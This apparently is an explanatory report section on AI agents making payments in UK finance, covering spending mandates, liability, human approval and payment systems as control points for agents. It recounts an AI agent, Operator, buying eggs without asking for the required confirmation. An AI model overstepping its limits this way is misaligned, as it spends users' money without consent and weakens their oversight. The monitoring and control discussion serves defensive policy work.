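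It is also unclear how much senior managers need to understand. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on this by the end of 2026. The Bank of England and the PRA planned to make AI a supervisory priority during the year, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*.

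### How an agent makes a payment

*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post by Munday on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes four stages in which the card company Visa expects people to hand over payments to agents. In the first, an agent only recommends products. In the second, it starts a payment that the user verifies. In the third, it pays by itself under rules the user set beforehand, so the user no longer reviews each payment. In the fourth, it manages whole chains of payments with other agents.

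No common standard governs how this works. Companies are developing separate methods for agents to exchange messages, use online checkouts and prove their identity, and some identity standards work only with certain card networks. The following purchase is therefore an invented example of how the parts could fit together.

Maria wants an agent to buy her groceries.

1. **Mandate.** In her bank's app, Maria authorises the agent to buy food from two named supermarkets. It may spend up to $80 on a purchase without asking her, and up to $120 in any seven days. The bank stores these terms.
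2. **Choice.** The agent compares prices and fills a $64 basket at one of the supermarkets.
3. **Identity.** The supermarket and the card network check that the agent is the one Maria registered. Some in the industry call this "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks make on people.
4. **Limits.** The bank's software checks the shop and the amount. The agent has already spent $30 that week, so the new total is $94, which is within the limit.
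5. **Approval.** Because the basket costs less than $80, the payment goes through without waiting. If it had cost $85, the bank would have held it until Maria approved it in the app.
6. **Later review.** Maria gets a receipt and can check it when she has time.

Payment systems are built to give the same result for the same input, but an agent may not be as predictable. Munday warns that it could retry a payment in unexpected ways or make far too many requests. Suppose the supermarket's confirmation gets lost and Maria's agent orders the same basket again. The second $64 order would bring the week's total to $158, so the bank would reject it. But if the basket had cost $40, both orders would have gone through, for a total of $110. The bank therefore also needs a check for duplicates.

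An agent can also make a purchase without getting the user's approval. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, another post on the staff blog, Denton recounts how a Washington Post journalist's agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation first but did not.

Maria's limits would not have stopped that purchase. The amount was below $80, and the shop could easily have been one of her two supermarkets. A spending limit caps the loss but does not block unwanted purchases below the limit. An approval step could have caught this one, but only if the agent could not skip it. The bank's software should therefore hold the payment until Maria approves it, instead of relying on the agent to ask her.

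Consortium members discussed this separation in June as "execution boundaries", controls that keep a model's reasoning apart from the actions a system can take. They thought the techniques for building these controls were increasingly well established.

### Who bears a wrong payment

Munday writes that whoever deploys an agent remains legally responsible for its actions, which rules out blaming the software. This does not settle who should pay for the eggs, because the user told the agent to shop, a technology company built it, and a bank or card network may have offered it to customers.

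Denton describes three approaches that legal scholars have discussed for assigning responsibility. One treats the agent as acting for the person who deployed it, so that person is responsible. Another treats it as a product, so its developer may be liable for a defect. The third makes the platform that hosts the agent responsible. In the case of Maria's groceries, the loss could fall on Maria, the developer or the platform, depending on the approach.

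In *Agents of change*, a speech given for the Bank of England in June, Sarah Breeden (2026) listed liability for mistaken and fraudulent payments among the biggest issues for regulation and industry standards. She also asked how users can securely consent to many transactions at once. Consent affects liability. Maria agreed to a set of limits, not to any particular basket. If the law treats her mandate as consent to everything within those limits, she has a weaker claim when the agent buys the wrong thing. If the law requires consent to each purchase, the bank has more reason to make her approve them all.

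The British finance ministry planned to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to AI agents. A report on AI adoption in British finance recommended using the consultation to create a "trust framework" for payments made by agents, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

Whatever rule emerges for dividing losses between users and developers will affect how carefully each designs its checks. A developer has little financial reason to stop an agent from overpaying if the user bears every loss within the mandate, and a user has little reason to set tight limits if the developer bears those losses.

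### What banks had tried

In December 2025, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters that they were working with the FCA to prepare trials of AI agents with retail customers (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). Until then, banks had mostly used agents in the back office. Possible uses included moving idle cash into a higher-paying account and adjusting investments when markets moved.

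Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had announced plans to build payments into agents' work. But by the end of June 2026, consumers and merchants used agents mainly for recommendations, and people made the payments themselves, according to Breeden. Trading firms mostly limited autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published in July, still described agent payments as an emerging use.

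In research for the FCA, a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million British adults, said they were likely to use AI that acts on its own within preset goals, Retail Banker International reports. They also worried about trust and control. The figures accompanied the Mills Review, an FCA study of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The review made seven priority recommendations in July, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026).

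This is evidence of preparation and interest, but not of how well agents handle customers' money. Banks preparing trials could help by publishing the share of agent payments that customers dispute and the share that an approval step would have stopped.

### The argument over human approval

Breeden said in her speech that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". That leaves room for people to approve some actions. She also argued that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and might need more sophisticated ways of assigning responsibility.

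The arithmetic supports Munday's view on small payments. She expects agents to make more payments of smaller amounts as they break up complex tasks. If an agent makes 200 small payments a day and its user spends ten seconds approving each, the approvals take 33 minutes. Very few of the payments are likely to be wrong, and people are bad at spotting rare errors.

The AI Consortium had debated the same question in February, according to the Bank of England. Some members thought keeping a human in the loop would become harder as firms adopted agents and moved them from the back office into dealings with the market. Others wanted a consistent definition of "human in the loop", since AI companies sell to many sectors. In June, members said human review may not be practical everywhere, although one of the group's case studies included it as a safeguard.

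One member suggested in February that firms may need to monitor the components of an AI system in real time, as well as its outputs. Suppose a fault in a supermarket's data makes every price a tenth of what it should be, and Maria's agent fills its baskets using those prices. The mistake appears in the payment only at checkout, after the agent has chosen. A monitor on the price data could raise an alert earlier. But monitoring ten components can produce ten streams of alerts that someone must also review.

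A Consortium workshop proposed four steps for unfamiliar AI failures: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. For a process as fast as Knight Capital's, containing the failure first would be safer.

Some members doubted that AI created new risks compared with ordinary trading algorithms. Others replied that AI systems behave less predictably and can spread errors on a larger scale. If a million customers like Maria use agents built on the same model, each with her limit of $120 a week, one shared fault could waste $120 million in a week without exceeding anyone's limit. Another workshop in the Consortium suggested that supervisors ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the behaviour of AI, as well as whether each firm can use it safely.

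### Payment systems as a control point

Denton argues that payment systems are a good place to exercise that kind of control. An agent can run on many computers in several countries, so it may have no single off switch. But to buy things, it usually has to go through one of a fairly small number of banks and card networks. These institutions can see, measure and refuse payments, as they already do to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules.

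He lists several possible measures. Regulators could require accounts that agents control to be registered, restrict what those accounts can buy, and cap the number or value of their payments. Banks could flag unusual payments and escalate them. In high-risk situations, authorities could cut off an agent's access. These restrictions would not apply to people's own accounts, and regulators could relax the measures if agents turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

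A card network could also notice a fault shared by a million grocery agents, even though no single customer can see it. If spending by agents built on one model suddenly doubled, the network could pause those agents and leave the others running.

This depends on knowing which payments come from agents. If Maria gives an agent her card number and password, its payments look like hers. Registration would miss careless users and criminals, the people it is most important to find. The inconsistent identity schemes that Munday describes make the problem harder.

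Agents could also use cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most economic activity still runs through regulated finance, and that people need exchanges to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. He acknowledges that decentralised systems might need other solutions. His claim that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale goes too far, because an agent that breaks into computers can do great damage without buying anything.

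A control point's effectiveness also depends on its operator, as TD Bank's unmonitored payments showed. Broad powers to cut off agents could stop payments that people depend on, a risk Consortium members raised about kill switches.

### Which actions have to wait

People in this debate disagree about which actions must wait for a person's approval, and whether limits and later review are enough for the others. Hardly anyone wants a person to approve every action, or wants no action to need approval.

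The case for requiring human approval before a payment is strongest when nobody can reverse the payment. A company's agent might send $40,000 to a new supplier by instant payment. If the supplier is a fraudster, the company can find the mistake in a review that afternoon but may not get the money back. A payment cap low enough to make the loss bearable would also block many real invoices. It makes sense for a person to approve the first payment to a new supplier, and for later payments that match an order to go through automatically.

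Limits and later review work much better for Maria's groceries. If she checks her receipts every four weeks, her agent can waste at most $480 before she notices. She may accept that risk to avoid having to approve each basket.

The earlier cost formulas for human review can suggest where to draw the line. Ignoring good payments that a person wrongly stops, approval is worth its cost when

p × (1 − m) × L > c

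where p is the chance that a payment is wrong, m is the share of wrong payments that the person approves anyway, L is the loss that she could not recover later, and c is the cost of her time. Suppose 1% of an agent's purchases are wrong, Maria would catch 80% of those, and each approval costs her 50 cents' worth of time. Approval is then worthwhile if the possible loss is above $62.50. If months of approving correct purchases make her careless and she catches only 20%, that figure rises to $250. Asking her about everything could therefore make her approval less useful for the payments that matter most.

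The formula uses the potential loss rather than the price, so a $300 coat that she can return for a $10 fee needs approval less than a nonrefundable $100 ticket.

Decisions about people's rights don't fit this calculation well, and spending caps don't protect anyone from a wrong decision, so the choice is between human review before the decision and human review after it. By default, EU law still prohibits leaving such decisions to a machine, while British law now generally accepts an automated decision followed by a right to human intervention. The British approach works only if people know they can object and the agency has enough staff to respond.

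The AI Act and the rules on automated decisions could both apply to software that refuses a person a $2,000 loan, but neither requires anyone to approve a company's $10 million payment to another company. Other rules may limit that payment, but the bank or the company usually decides whether a person has to approve it. As with the Revlon payment, approvers may miss a mistake, so a firm that holds an agent's payment for approval also has to give the approver the original invoice to check it against, not just the agent's summary.
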